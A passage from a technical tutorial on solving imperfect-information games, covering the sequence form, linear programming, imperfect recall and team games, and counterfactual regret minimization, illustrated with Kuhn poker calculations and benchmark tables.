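To recover the behavior strategy, we divide each entry by the value of its parent sequence. With the King, Player 1 checks half the time and then calls a bet with probability (1/2) ÷ (1/2) = 1. With the Jack, he folds to a bet with probability (5/6) ÷ (5/6) = 1. Kuhn's solution gives this equilibrium strategy for *α* = 1/6. At *α* = 1/3, Player 1 always bets his King. Since he never checks it, calculating his response to a bet would mean dividing 0 by 0. Kroer notes that we can choose any probabilities in such cases.

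Converting the behavior strategy back to a mixture gives eight plans instead of the original three, because Player 1 draws his action independently for each of the three cards and has two possibilities with each. The plan of betting the Jack, calling with the Queen and betting the King now has weight 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/24, down from 1/6. Both mixtures have the same sequence form and give Player 1 the same expected payoff against every opponent.

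### Payoffs and corners

With sequence-form strategies *x* and *y* for the two players, the probability of reaching a terminal node *z* has three factors: the probability $p(z)$ of the chance moves on the way, the *x*-value of Player 1's last sequence and the *y*-value of Player 2's last sequence. Writing $\sigma_1(z)$ and $\sigma_2(z)$ for these sequences, Player 1's expected payoff is

$$\sum_z p(z)\,u_1(z)\,x_{\sigma_1(z)}\,y_{\sigma_2(z)} = x^\top U y .$$

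This formula is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in *x* when *y* is fixed and linear in *y* when *x* is fixed. The troublesome term $\tfrac16\cdot2\cdot c\,b\,k$ becomes $\tfrac13\,x_{K,\text{call}}\,b$, which has only one factor from each player. The formula has the same form as the one for a payoff table, except that the rows and columns of *U* stand for sequences.

Each terminal node contributes to one cell of *U*, and all other cells are zero. For Kuhn poker, *U* has 13 rows, 13 columns and 30 nonzero cells, whereas the table of plans has 27 × 64 = 1,728 entries. With a 52-card deck, *U* has 209 rows, 209 columns and 13,260 nonzero cells, whereas the table of plans has about 10⁵⁶ entries.

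The corners of the strategy polytope correspond exactly to the plans. Each plan corresponds to a vector with a 1 for every sequence it contains and a 0 for every other sequence. Such a vector is a corner because all entries in the polytope lie between 0 and 1, so it can't be the midpoint of two different points in the polytope. Conversely, every point in the polytope is a mixture of plans, because we can turn it into a behavior strategy and then draw the actions in advance. A point that isn't itself a plan therefore lies between other points and can't be a corner.

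A shape can have many more corners than the number of inequalities needed to describe it. A cube in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, but 200 inequalities describe it completely. Player 2's strategy polytope in Kuhn poker is a six-dimensional cube with 64 corners, because all six of her decision points follow the empty sequence. Player 1's is a product of three triangles, one for each card. The corners of each triangle are his three options with that card.

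When the opponent's strategy is fixed, the payoff is linear, so it reaches its maximum over the polytope at a corner. Each corner is a plan, which means some plan is always a best reply. A learner's regret is therefore the same whether it is measured against the best point in the polytope or the best of the *N* plans.

### The linear program

In a two-player zero-sum game, we want the *x* that does best against the most damaging *y*. We can find this *x* with *linear programming*, which maximizes a linear function under linear constraints.

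Fix *x* and consider Player 2's reply. Working up from the ends of her decision tree, she can compute a number $v_j$ for each decision point *j*: the lowest amount to which she can hold Player 1 from there on, weighted by the probability that chance and Player 1's moves lead there. At *j* she picks the action that is cheapest for her, so $v_j$ can't exceed the cost of any action. If we write each of these limits as an inequality and let *x* vary as well, we get

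$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize}\quad & v_\varnothing\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v_j\le\sum_\sigma x_\sigma U_{\sigma,jb}+\sum_{j'\in C_{jb}}v_{j'} \quad\text{for every } j \text{ and action } b,\\
& v_\varnothing\le\sum_\sigma x_\sigma U_{\sigma,\varnothing}+\sum_{j'\in C_\varnothing}v_{j'},\\
& x \text{ in Player 1's strategy polytope.}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $C_{jb}$ contains Player 2's next decision points after she plays *b* at *j*, and $C_\varnothing$ contains her first decision points. The sums over *σ* add up the payoffs from hands in which she does not act again.

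We can check the program on the strategy from the example. Suppose Player 2 holds a Queen and faces a bet. Folding adds (1/6)(1/6 + 1/2) = 1/9 to her expected loss, because she loses one chip whether Player 1 holds the Jack or the King. Calling adds (1/6)(−2 × 1/6 + 2 × 1/2), which is also 1/9. The six values are as follows.

| Player 2's situation | Cheapest action | $v_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, after a check | check or bet | 1/4 |
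| Queen, after a check | check | −1/18 |
| King, after a check | bet | −7/18 |
| Jack, after a bet | fold | 1/12 |
| Queen, after a bet | fold or call | 1/9 |
| King, after a bet | call | −1/18 |

They add up to −1/18, the value of the game, so no other *x* can do better.

The program has one variable for each of Player 1's sequences, one for each of Player 2's decision points, and one for Player 2's empty sequence. That makes 20 variables in Kuhn poker and 314 in the 52-card version. The nonzero coefficients come from the terminal nodes and from the links between decision points and their parent sequences, so the program's size grows in proportion to the game tree. Linear programming has polynomial-time algorithms, so we can solve any two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of its tree, however many plans it has. Player 2's strategy comes from the same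 program with the roles reversed.

### Who found it

Romanovskii published the idea in the Soviet Union in 1962, in a short paper that reduced games with "complete memory" to matrix games with linear constraints. The paper had little influence in the West, where others rediscovered the idea three decades later. Miltersen and Sørensen credit Romanovskii with finding it earlier and independently.

In 1992, Koller and Megiddo gave a polynomial-time algorithm that described one player's strategies by sequences but kept a separate constraint for each of the opponent's plans. The resulting program was exponentially long, so they used the ellipsoid method, which can solve such a program without writing out all its constraints but is slow in practice. In 1994, they and von Stengel described both players' strategies by sequences, which produced the short program above and let ordinary software solve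 it. Von Stengel set out the sequence form as a general replacement for the normal form in 1996. A companion paper by all three, in the same issue of *Games and Economic Behavior*, applied it to two-player games that are not zero-sum. The equilibrium conditions for these games form a *linear complementarity problem*, in which certain pairs of variables may not both be positive. The algorithm for solving it works well in practice but is not polynomial.

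The linear program guarantees only the value of the game. Miltersen and Sørensen demonstrate this with a version of Kuhn poker that uses an Ace, a King and a Queen and allows one raise. In the computed equilibrium, Player 1 checks his Ace, and Player 2 sometimes bluffs with her Queen. Player 1 then only calls, although he holds the best card and cannot lose by raising. A sensible opponent would fold to the raise, so including it would not increase Player 1's guaranteed payoff, but without it he fails to profit from a careless opponent's mistakes. Miltersen and Sørensen fixed this by requiring every action to have a tiny positive probability, which they handled symbolically. They proved that the modified program can still be solved in polynomial time.

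### Why very large games need other methods

Game theorists soon applied the program to poker. Miltersen and Sørensen report that Billings and colleagues used it on simplified versions of Texas hold'em with roughly ten million positions each, and that Gilpin and Sandholm solved a smaller variant called Rhode Island hold'em. Full limit hold'em is about thirty billion times the size of each of Billings's versions.

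At that scale the obstacle is memory. Linear programming software normally stores all the nonzero entries of *U*. The standard methods also solve large systems of equations at every step, and the intermediate results can take up far more space than *U*. Iterative methods don't have to store *U*, because they need only the products $Uy$ and $U^\top x$, which they can compute by walking through the tree. They also improve gradually and can stop once the error is small enough, since an exact solution adds little when the game being solved is already a simplification. In 2015, Bowling and colleagues used an iterative method to solve limit hold'em to within a very small error.

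### Players who forget

Everything so far assumes perfect recall, which Player 1 lacks in the following game. He chooses left or right, forgets his choice, and then chooses left or right again. Player 2 sees neither choice and guesses "left" or "right". Player 1 wins a chip from her if his two choices match and her guess differs from them. Otherwise, neither player wins anything.

If Player 1 tosses a coin beforehand and writes either "left, left" or "right, right" on a slip of paper, his choices always match and Player 2 guesses wrong half the time, so he earns 1/2. If he instead uses a behavior strategy, he chooses independently each time, going left with probability *p* the first time and *q* the second. He earns *pq* if Player 2 guesses "right" and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if she guesses "left". The product of these is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is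 at most 1/4, half of what he earns with the coin toss.

Kuhn's proof fails at the second decision point, which contains one node where Player 1 has gone left and another where he has gone right. The coin-toss strategy always goes left again at the first node and right again at the other, but a behavior strategy must go left with the same probability at both.

Forgetting also makes optimization hard, even without an opponent. Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that solving zero-sum games without perfect recall is *NP-hard*, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. A one-player game built from a logical formula shows why. The formula consists of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", each with three different variables. Chance picks a clause and shows it to the player, who names one of its variables. He then forgets the clause, remembers only the variable, and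 must declare it true or false. He wins if his declaration makes the clause true. Because he answers the same way whichever clause he came from, he can be sure of winning only if a single assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. The tree has only six terminal nodes per clause, but finding the player's best strategy decides whether the formula is satisfiable, which is the NP-complete problem *3-SAT*.

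### Teams that cannot talk

We can treat any team as a single forgetful player if its members share a payoff and cannot communicate during play, like the partners in bridge. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the converse also holds, because giving each of a forgetful player's information sets to a different team member turns the game into a team game.

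A signaling game illustrates the value of coordination. Chance picks a bit, 0 or 1, and only the first team member sees it. She publicly announces a bit, which may be false. Her teammate and an opponent then both guess the true bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If the teammates randomize separately, the value of the game to them is −1/2. But they can agree on a coin toss before the game. The first member then announces the true bit after heads and the opposite after tails, so her teammate can always decode the message while the opponent learns nothing. This raises the value to 0.

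To find such strategies, Carminati and colleagues replace the team with an imaginary coordinator who has perfect recall. In poker, the coordinator sees the bets but not the team's cards. When a member has to act, the coordinator issues a *prescription*, which names an action for every hand that member might hold. The member takes the action named for her actual hand, and the coordinator then rules out every hand for which the prescription named a different action. The hands and nodes that remain possible form the coordinator's *belief*. The members don't have to talk during the game, because they can draw the coordinator's plan in advance and each work through it on their own.

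The resulting *belief game* has perfect recall, and its plans match those of the original game one to one and earn the same payoffs, so the sequence form applies again. But if the original game has depth *d* and at most *b* actions at each node, the belief game can have up to $b^{d(2k+1)}$ nodes. The number *k*, which the paper calls the *information complexity*, measures how unevenly information is spread within a team. It is roughly the largest number of private situations the team's members could be in, given what they know in common, at any point in the game. With perfect recall, *k* is 1.

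Much of the belief game is repetition, because what can happen next depends only on the current belief and not on how the coordinator arrived at it. Carminati and colleagues therefore merge all the coordinator's decision points that have the same belief. The tree becomes a *directed acyclic graph*, in which different paths can lead to the same point but no path returns to where it started. They call it the *team belief DAG*. The constraints look almost the same as in the sequence form, except that a decision point *s* can now have several parents, whose values we add up:

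$$\sum_{p\in P_s}x_p=\sum_a x_{sa}.$$

The graph has at most $|H|(b+1)^{k+1}$ edges for each team, where |*H*| is the number of nodes in the original game tree. The power of *b* + 1 comes from listing the possibilities in each of the *k* private situations, which a plan either never reaches or answers with one of at most *b* actions. The exponent no longer depends on the depth, but it still grows with *k*.

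In the paper's experiments, *k* mattered much more than the size of the game tree. The table shows games in which a team of two plays against one opponent. The comparison method, *column generation*, starts with a few plans for the team and adds useful ones one at a time. Times include setting up the problem and solving to within 0.001.

| Game | Nodes in the tree | *k* | Edges in the team's graph | Time with the graph | Time with column generation |
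|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 15.6 million | 71 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | – | out of memory | 0.9 seconds |
| Liar's dice, 4-sided | 524,225 | 8 | 13.7 million | 86 seconds | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Leduc poker, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 4.2 million | 29 seconds | over 6 hours |

The smallest of these trees led to the largest graph that fit in memory. The belief game for the same version of Kuhn poker has 618 million nodes, so merging helped a great deal, but not enough to compete with column generation. In Texas hold'em with two teams of two, each player can hold 1,326 different hands, which gives *k* ≤ 2,652. The paper rightly calls this small compared with the number of nodes in the game, but as an exponent it is still far too large to be practical.

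### Could the dependence on *k* be avoided?

Carminati and colleagues call their size bound "essentially optimal" based on two results that assume unproved statements from complexity theory. One of those assumptions has since turned out to be false.

The *exponential time hypothesis* held that solving 3-SAT with *n* variables takes time at least $2^{cn}$ for some constant *c* > 0. From it the paper derived that no algorithm can find a forgetful player's best strategy in time $2^{o(k)}$ times a polynomial in the size of the game, where $o(k)$ stands for anything that grows more slowly than *k*. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in time

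$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

times a polynomial. An internal Claude model found a similar result independently, which Anthropic (2026) published as *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and a simpler refutation followed within a month, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The lower bound of $2^{o(k)}$ has therefore lost its premise and no longer rules anything out. This does not supply a faster algorithm for team games, because the proof turned formulas into games and not games into formulas.

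The paper's other result is that, for any function *f*, no algorithm runs in time *f*(*k*) times a polynomial in the size of the tree. If this result holds, the exponential part of the bound must depend on the number of actions *b*. The result needs only the weaker assumption that no algorithm with that kind of running time can decide whether a graph contains *k* nodes that are all connected to each other (FPT ≠ W[1]). The exponential time hypothesis implied this assumption, so the refutation of that hypothesis removes one reason to believe the assumption, but it could still be true.

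The improvement for 3-SAT is also very gradual. Ignoring constants, the exponent shrinks relative to *n* by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$, which is only 8/6 when *n* is 2⁶⁴ and logarithms are base 2. Koller and Megiddo's NP-hardness result does not depend on either assumption. Unless P = NP, forgetful players have no general counterpart to the sequence form, which gives players with perfect recall a polynomial-size description that we can build and optimize over in polynomial time.

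## Why is each round of learning expected to take time linear in the game tree?

With perfect recall, a learner can work on the strategy polytope instead of the table of plans. In round *t* it chooses a sequence-form strategy $x_t$ and receives a payoff vector $u_t$ with one entry per sequence, and its payoff is still $\langle u_t,x_t\rangle$. Each round requires computing $u_t$ from the opponent's current strategy and using it to update $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$. The standard algorithms do both in time proportional to the number of nodes in the game tree, a property Farina and colleagues call crucial for large games.

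### Computing the payoffs

If Player 2 uses the sequence-form strategy *y*, the payoff of Player 1's sequence *σ* is

$$u(\sigma)=\sum_{z:\,\sigma_1(z)=\sigma}p(z)\,u_1(z)\,y_{\sigma_2(z)} .$$

Each terminal node *z* belongs to exactly one of Player 1's sequences, so a program can add each node's term to that sequence's entry in one pass over the terminal nodes. It computes the factor $p(z)\,y_{\sigma_2(z)}$ by walking down from the root and keeping a running product of the probabilities of chance's and Player 2's moves. This takes at most one multiplication per edge.

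Take the cautious Player 2 from the first payoff-table example, who bets or calls with a King and otherwise checks or folds. The walk through Kuhn poker gives Player 1 these payoffs:

| Card | Bet | Check | Fold after checking | Call after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Queen | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| King | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The "Check" column contains only the hands that end when Player 2 also checks. If Player 1 has the Queen, this happens when Player 2 has the Jack, so Player 1 wins one chip in one deal out of six. If Player 2 has the King, she bets, and the payoff goes into one of the last two columns.

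### A best response in one pass

These twelve numbers are enough to find Player 1's best plan against this opponent. We start at his last decision points and work up, computing

$$v_j=\max_a\Big[u(ja)+\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}v_{j'}\Big],$$

where $C_{ja}$ contains his next decision points after he plays *a* at *j*. With a Jack, folding to a bet costs 1/6 and calling costs 1/3, so he would fold. Checking is therefore worth −1/6 − 1/6 = −1/3, and betting is worth −1/6, so he should bluff. With a Queen he should check and then fold, for a total of 0, and with a King both opening actions earn 1/3. The sum is −1/6 + 0 + 1/3 = 1/6, exactly what the bluffing plan earned in the earlier example, so none of his 27 plans does better.

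This is backward induction, which failed on Kuhn poker when neither player's strategy was known. It works here because Player 2's strategy is fixed, so the odds at each information set are known and already included in the payoffs. The pass finds the best of all *N* plans but visits each sequence only once.

Researchers use the same calculation to measure a strategy's *exploitability*, which is how far its earnings fall below the value of the game when the opponent makes the best reply. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, were the first to do this for serious strategies in limit hold'em, where the tree had previously been too large for even one pass.

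### Why linear time is a floor

To compute the payoff of each sequence correctly, a program must read the payoff at every terminal node *z* that chance and the opponent reach with positive probability. If it skipped one, adding one chip to the payoff there would leave its answer unchanged but raise the correct payoff of the sequence $\sigma_1(z)$ by $p(z)\,y_{\sigma_2(z)}$, so the program would be wrong in at least one of the two games. When every move offers at least two options, terminal nodes make up more than half of the tree, so reading all their payoffs takes time linear in its size.

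This argument assumes that the opponent might reach any terminal node and that the payoffs follow no pattern. The cautious Player 2 never randomizes, so only 14 of the 30 terminal nodes in Kuhn poker can occur against her, and a program could ignore the other 16. A learner's own strategy can also allow it to skip parts of the tree. Brown and Sandholm (2017) temporarily drop actions that have performed badly, and prove that this speeds up convergence in zero-sum games.

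Poker payoffs do follow a pattern. In the 52-card version of Kuhn poker, 2,652 terminal nodes come after two checks, one for each deal, but Player 1 wins a chip from every lower card and loses one to every higher card. A program can therefore go through the cards in order, keep a running total of Player 2's probabilities, and compute the payoffs for all 52 of Player 1's cards in one pass. In Texas hold'em, two hands cannot contain the same card, so Johanson and colleagues subtract the impossible combinations from the totals. Their method runs 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands. They also use a smaller tree that contains only public events, and carry a list of probabilities for all the private hands through it at once. They estimate that this sped up the computation by another factor of 110.

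*Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) presents an algorithm that looks for such patterns automatically. It factors the payoff matrix into pieces with far fewer nonzero entries, in some games by several orders of magnitude. A learner could read every payoff once, factor the matrix, and use the pieces in all later rounds.

A round therefore needs at least linear time if it computes exact payoffs for all sequences from an arbitrary list of payoffs. Some useful algorithms avoid this limit by estimating the payoffs from a sample of the tree.

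### Updating the strategy

The second job also takes at least linear time in the number of sequences, because a strategy has one entry per sequence and all of them may change. Multiplicative weights on the table of plans takes far longer than this minimum. Leduc poker, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, has only 288 information sets, but *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) puts its number of deterministic strategies at more than 10⁸⁶.

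Another approach is to move $x_t$ a small step in the direction of $u_t$. This usually leads out of the polytope, so the learner then has to find the nearest point inside, which is called a *projection*. A general-purpose solver can do this in polynomial time, but it typically has to solve systems of linear equations, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for *n* unknowns unless the solver can exploit zeros in the equations. *Interior-point methods*, a standard way to solve linear programs, have the same bottleneck. They were still good enough to solve Rhode Island hold'em. Merging equivalent cards left a linear program with about 1.2 million rows and columns, which took eight days and 25 gigabytes of memory to solve, according to Farina (2023), in *Scalability-enhancing techniques*.

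A recursive update avoids these equations by using the tree. It resembles the best-response pass, but with an average in place of the maximum:

$$v_j=\sum_a b_j(a)\Big[u(ja)+\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}v_{j'}\Big],$$

where $b_j(a)$ is the current probability of *a* at *j*. The expression in brackets is the value of action *a*, so each decision point gets a short payoff vector for its own actions and can adjust their probabilities with a rule such as multiplicative weights. A second pass, from the root down, multiplies the new probabilities together to give $x_{t+1}$. *Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR), the most widely used method for large poker games, works this way, with a small separate learner at every decision point.

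Suppose Player 1 currently plays every action with probability 1/2 against the cautious Player 2. With a Jack, his second decision point is worth −1/4, the average of −1/6 and −1/3. Checking is then worth −1/6 − 1/4 = −5/12, and betting is worth −1/6. He therefore bluffs more often in the next round.

### Cost per round and number of rounds

The table compares these methods on the four-round example, with an opponent choosing the signals. The game tree has 511 nodes, 256 of them terminal. The table also includes five- and six-round versions.

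| Rounds of play | Nodes in the tree | Steps in the two recursive passes | $n^3$ for *n* sequences | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 511 | 340 | 4.9 million | 32,768 |
| 5 | 2,047 | 1,364 | 320 million | about 2 × 10⁹ |
| 6 | 8,191 | 5,460 | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | about 9 × 10¹⁸ |

Total work is the work per round times the number of rounds, so a method with faster rounds could still take longer overall if it needed far more of them. According to the regret bounds that Farina and colleagues list, separate multiplicative-weights learners at the decision points may need 16 times as many rounds of learning as multiplicative weights on the plans of the four-round game. The factor is the number of choices in a plan, 15, plus one for the empty sequence. But each round of learning on the plans takes about 260,000 additions, because a plan's payoff is the sum of eight entries, one for each signal history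 before the last move. A round on the tree takes about 600 operations, including the 256 payoffs. Ignoring constants, the tree method does about 27 times less work in total. With five rounds of play, it does about 450,000 times less.

Interior-point methods need fewer steps to reach high accuracy, but each step takes more computation. Zhang and Sandholm note that the number of steps in standard linear-programming algorithms grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The bound for multiplicative weights grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and multiplies $1/\varepsilon^2$ by 10,000. Interior-point methods are therefore attractive for small games, as long as each step is still practical to compute.

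Bowling and colleagues ran a variant of CFR for limit hold'em on 4,800 processor cores, and each round took 61 minutes. After 1,579 rounds and 68.5 days, they had a strategy with an exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind (the game's basic bet) per hand. If the time per round had grown with the 1.5th power of the number of merged decision points (about 1.4 × 10¹³) instead of linearly, a single round would have taken more than 400 years. If it had grown with the square, a round would have taken over a billion years.

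On trees of this size, linear time is about the practical limit for each round, and even a plain walk through every node is too slow. At three billion states per second, visiting all 3.2 × 10¹⁷ states once would take more than three years. Johanson and colleagues, who used a higher count of the states, estimated ten years. Bowling and colleagues could finish a round in an hour because their program merged equivalent cards and handled many private hands together.

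### Spreading a round over many processors

Tammelin, Burch and colleagues also had to divide the work. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (2015) describes how they cut the tree after the second betting round. One machine handled the top part and sent probabilities to 110,565 smaller pieces on the other machines, which sent values back. Each piece needed at most 2,352 probabilities, one for each private hand each player could hold.

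Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, cut the tree at every level. They first distinguish the original version of CFR, which takes time linear in the game tree, from a version based on the sequence form, which produces the same strategies but updates them on each player's own, usually smaller, decision tree. The second version still has to compute the payoff vector, which in the worst case takes time linear in the game tree, but this is one multiplication of a sparse matrix by a vector, an operation computers can easily split up. In 52-card Kuhn poker, the payoff computation covers 13,260 terminal nodes, while each player's update covers only 208 non-empty sequences.

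To compute the update, Kim and Sandholm write each level of the decision tree as a sparse matrix. Multiplying by these matrices from the top down produces the new strategy, and multiplying from the bottom up produces the values $v_j$. Nodes on the same level don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process them simultaneously. The total work is still linear in the size of the decision tree, but the longest chain of operations that must run one after another is only of order $k\log B$, where *k* is the height of the tree and *B* is the largest number of children of any node. The logarithm comes from adding *B* numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on.

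The experiments tested the method on seven games from OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's game-research library, and compared it with the library's own C++ program on an ordinary processor.

| Game | Nodes in the tree | Time per round, OpenSpiel | Time per round, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 58 | 0.039 ms | 14.3 ms |
| Leduc poker | 9,400 | 13.4 ms | 25.2 ms |
| Tiny battleship | 59,000 | 168 ms | 24.2 ms |
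| Liar's dice | 290,000 | 60.8 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Small battleship | 2.3 million | 5.38 s | 25.7 ms |
| Medium battleship | 15 million | 22.8 s | 19.4 ms |
| Large battleship | 52 million | 89.6 s | 22.0 ms |

The GPU version is about 360 times slower on Kuhn poker and 4,100 times faster on large battleship. Kim and Sandholm's own program took 19.6 seconds per round on large battleship without parallelism, so parallelism contributed a factor of about 900 to the speedup. The remaining factor of 4.6 comes from other differences between the programs.

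The GPU times hardly depend on the size of the tree, which suggests that overhead dominates. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) reduces this overhead by preparing everything except the numbers in advance, since the tree and the order of operations are the same in every round. It records the GPU's instructions once and replays them with a single command. On eight games, it ran 30 to 80 times faster per round than Kim and Sandholm's program on the same GPU. Even on eight ordinary processor threads, it was 2 to 51 times faster than their GPU program, so much of the gain comes from organizing the work better.

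Li and Huang also write that no earlier GPU program had beaten efficient code on ordinary processors. Their measurements don't quite support this, because Kim and Sandholm's program was faster than LiteEFG, an optimized single-threaded library, on the four largest trees. It was also slightly faster than Li and Huang's program on a separate hold'em endgame with 36 million states, taking 11.8 seconds for 1,000 rounds compared with 13.9. That endgame has 83 times as many states as the largest of the eight test games, and Li and Huang's program took about 35 times as long per round, so at this scale the size of the tree again affects the time per round.

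In real-time play, shortcuts that reduce computation matter more than the number of processors. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports learning rounds of 47 to 54 milliseconds for hold'em after the first betting round. The game tree has over a billion states and stops at the end of the current betting round. Using five processor threads instead of one made these learning rounds only about 3.3 times faster. The program also saves time by removing weak actions before it starts, grouping states into two million information sets, and evaluating each showdown in a single sweep over the sorted hands.

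Parallelism shortens a round but does not reduce the memory it needs. Kim and Sandholm's method still takes space linear in the decision tree, and they caution that the method does not necessarily make larger games solvable. Storing the strategy and regrets for limit hold'em would have taken 262 tebibytes, which Tammelin and colleagues compressed to 10.9.

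## How can separate learners at each decision point solve the whole game?

CFR places a learner at every decision point, and each learner adjusts only the probabilities of its own actions. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues proved in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) that if every local learner has low regret, measured with the right local payoffs, the player has low regret in the whole game. This is not obvious, because the value of an action at one decision point can depend on what another learner does. In Kuhn poker, for example, the value of checking a Jack depends on how the player will answer a bet afterwards, which a different learner controls.

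### Counterfactual value

The right local payoff is the expression in brackets in the recursive update. In round *t*, the *counterfactual value* of action *a* at decision point *j* is

$$q^t_j(a)=u_t(ja)+\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}v^t_{j'}, \qquad\text{where}\qquad v^t_j=\sum_a b^t_j(a)\,q^t_j(a).$$

The counterfactual value of action *a* at decision point *j* is the player's expected payoff from hands that pass through *j*, calculated as if she had done everything she could to reach *j*, chosen *a*, and then returned to her current strategy. The value is weighted by the probabilities with which chance and the opponent lead to *j*, since $u_t$ contains them, but not by her own probabilities on the way to *j*, which is why it is called counterfactual.

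Suppose Player 1 currently bets with every King but would fold a King if he checked and faced a bet. If we weighted the payoffs by his own probability of checking, which is zero, the learner for that call-or-fold decision would receive only zeros and never change. The algorithm would then keep undervaluing a check with the King. With counterfactual values, the learner learns that calling is better, even though the situation never arises in play.

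### Local regrets add up

The regret of the learner at *j* after *T* rounds is

$$R_j=\max_a\sum_{t=1}^T q^t_j(a)-\sum_{t=1}^T v^t_j .$$

Write $z^+$ for the larger of *z* and 0. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the player's total regret $R_T$ satisfies

$$R_T\le\sum_j R_j^+ .$$

We prove this by working up from the ends of the decision tree. Let $F_j$ be the regret from *j* onward, which is the total that the best fixed plan from *j* onward would have earned over the *T* rounds, minus the total $\sum_t v^t_j$ that the learners earned. At a last decision point, a plan is a single action, so $F_j=R_j$.

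Higher up, a plan starts with some action *a* and continues at each decision point *j′* that can follow. The best continuation at *j′* earns $\sum_t v^t_{j'}+F_{j'}$, by the definition of $F_{j'}$. The best plan that starts with *a* therefore earns

$$\sum_t u_t(ja)+\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}\Big(\sum_t v^t_{j'}+F_{j'}\Big)=\sum_t q^t_j(a)+\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}F_{j'} .$$

Subtracting $\sum_t v_j^t$ and choosing the best *a* gives

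$$F_j=\max_a\Big[\sum_t\big(q^t_j(a)-v^t_j\big)+\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}F_{j'}\Big]\le R_j+\sum_a\sum_{j'\in C_{ja}}F^+_{j'} .$$

If each $F_{j'}^+$ is at most the sum of the positive local regrets at $j'$ and below, the same bound holds for $j$. Repeating this step extends the bound to the player's first decision points, whose values of $F_j$ add up to $R_T$. Perfect recall ensures that each decision point has only one parent sequence, so we never count a local regret twice.

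The last inequality is loose because it replaces the best action with a sum over all actions. A single plan never reaches the decision points behind the actions it rejects, so their regrets don't contribute to the regret against that plan. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) gives a tighter version that weights each local regret by the probability that the comparison strategy plays the actions leading to that point. In the four-round example, only 15 of the 85 local regrets contribute to the regret against any one plan.

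### Regret matching and the full algorithm

The decomposition holds for any local learning rule. Zinkevich and colleagues used regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell had published in 2000. The learner keeps a running regret for each action,

$$R^t_j(a)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(q^s_j(a)-v^s_j\big),$$

and plays each action in proportion to its positive regret:

$$b^{t+1}_j(a)=\frac{R^t_j(a)^+}{\sum_{a'}R^t_j(a')^+}.$$

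If no action has positive regret, the rule gives every action the same probability. It has no learning rate, and multiplying all the payoffs by a positive constant does not change the probabilities. This is useful in a tree, where counterfactual values can be tiny at decision points that chance and the opponent rarely lead to. Multiplicative weights would need a learning rate suited to each decision point.

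One round of CFR for one player goes as follows.

1. Compute the action probabilities at every decision point from the stored regrets.
2. Multiply them together from the root down to get the sequence-form strategy $x_t$, and add $x_t$ to a running total.
3. Compute the payoff vector $u_t$ from the opponent's current strategy.
4. Work up from the ends of the decision tree to compute $q^t_j(a)$ and $v^t_j$.
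5. Add $q^t_j(a)-v^t_j$ to the stored regret of each action.

After the last round, the running total gives the average strategy:

$$\bar b_j(a)=\frac{\sum_t x^t_{ja}}{\sum_t x^t_{p_j}}=\frac{\sum_t x^t_{p_j}\,b^t_j(a)}{\sum_t x^t_{p_j}} .$$

The average weights each round's action probabilities at *j* by the player's own probability of reaching *j* in that round. An unweighted average would bring back the problem of the player who sometimes folds the best card in the deck. The regrets use different weights, the probabilities of chance and the opponent.

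### Two rounds by hand

Suppose both players start CFR on Kuhn poker by choosing every action with probability 1/2, and both update at the same time. In round 1, Player 1's payoffs with the Jack are the same as against the cautious Player 2, who also bets or calls half the time, with one of the two cards she might hold. Betting is therefore worth −1/6 and checking −5/12. The average is −7/24, so betting has a regret of −1/6 + 7/24 = 1/8 and checking a regret of −1/8. In round 2, Player 1 always bets with the Jack.

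Player 2 has also updated by the same calculation, and she now bets after every check and calls a bet with a Queen or a King. If Player 1 bluffs with the Jack, he therefore loses two chips against either card, for a counterfactual value of (1/6)(−2 − 2) = −2/3. If he checks and then folds, he loses one chip, for −1/3.

| Player 1 with a Jack | Bet | Check | Fold after checking | Call after checking |
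|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual value, round 1 | −1/6 | −5/12 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| Regret after round 1 | 1/8 | −1/8 | 1/12 | −1/12 |
| Probability in round 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual value, round 2 | −2/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −2/3 |
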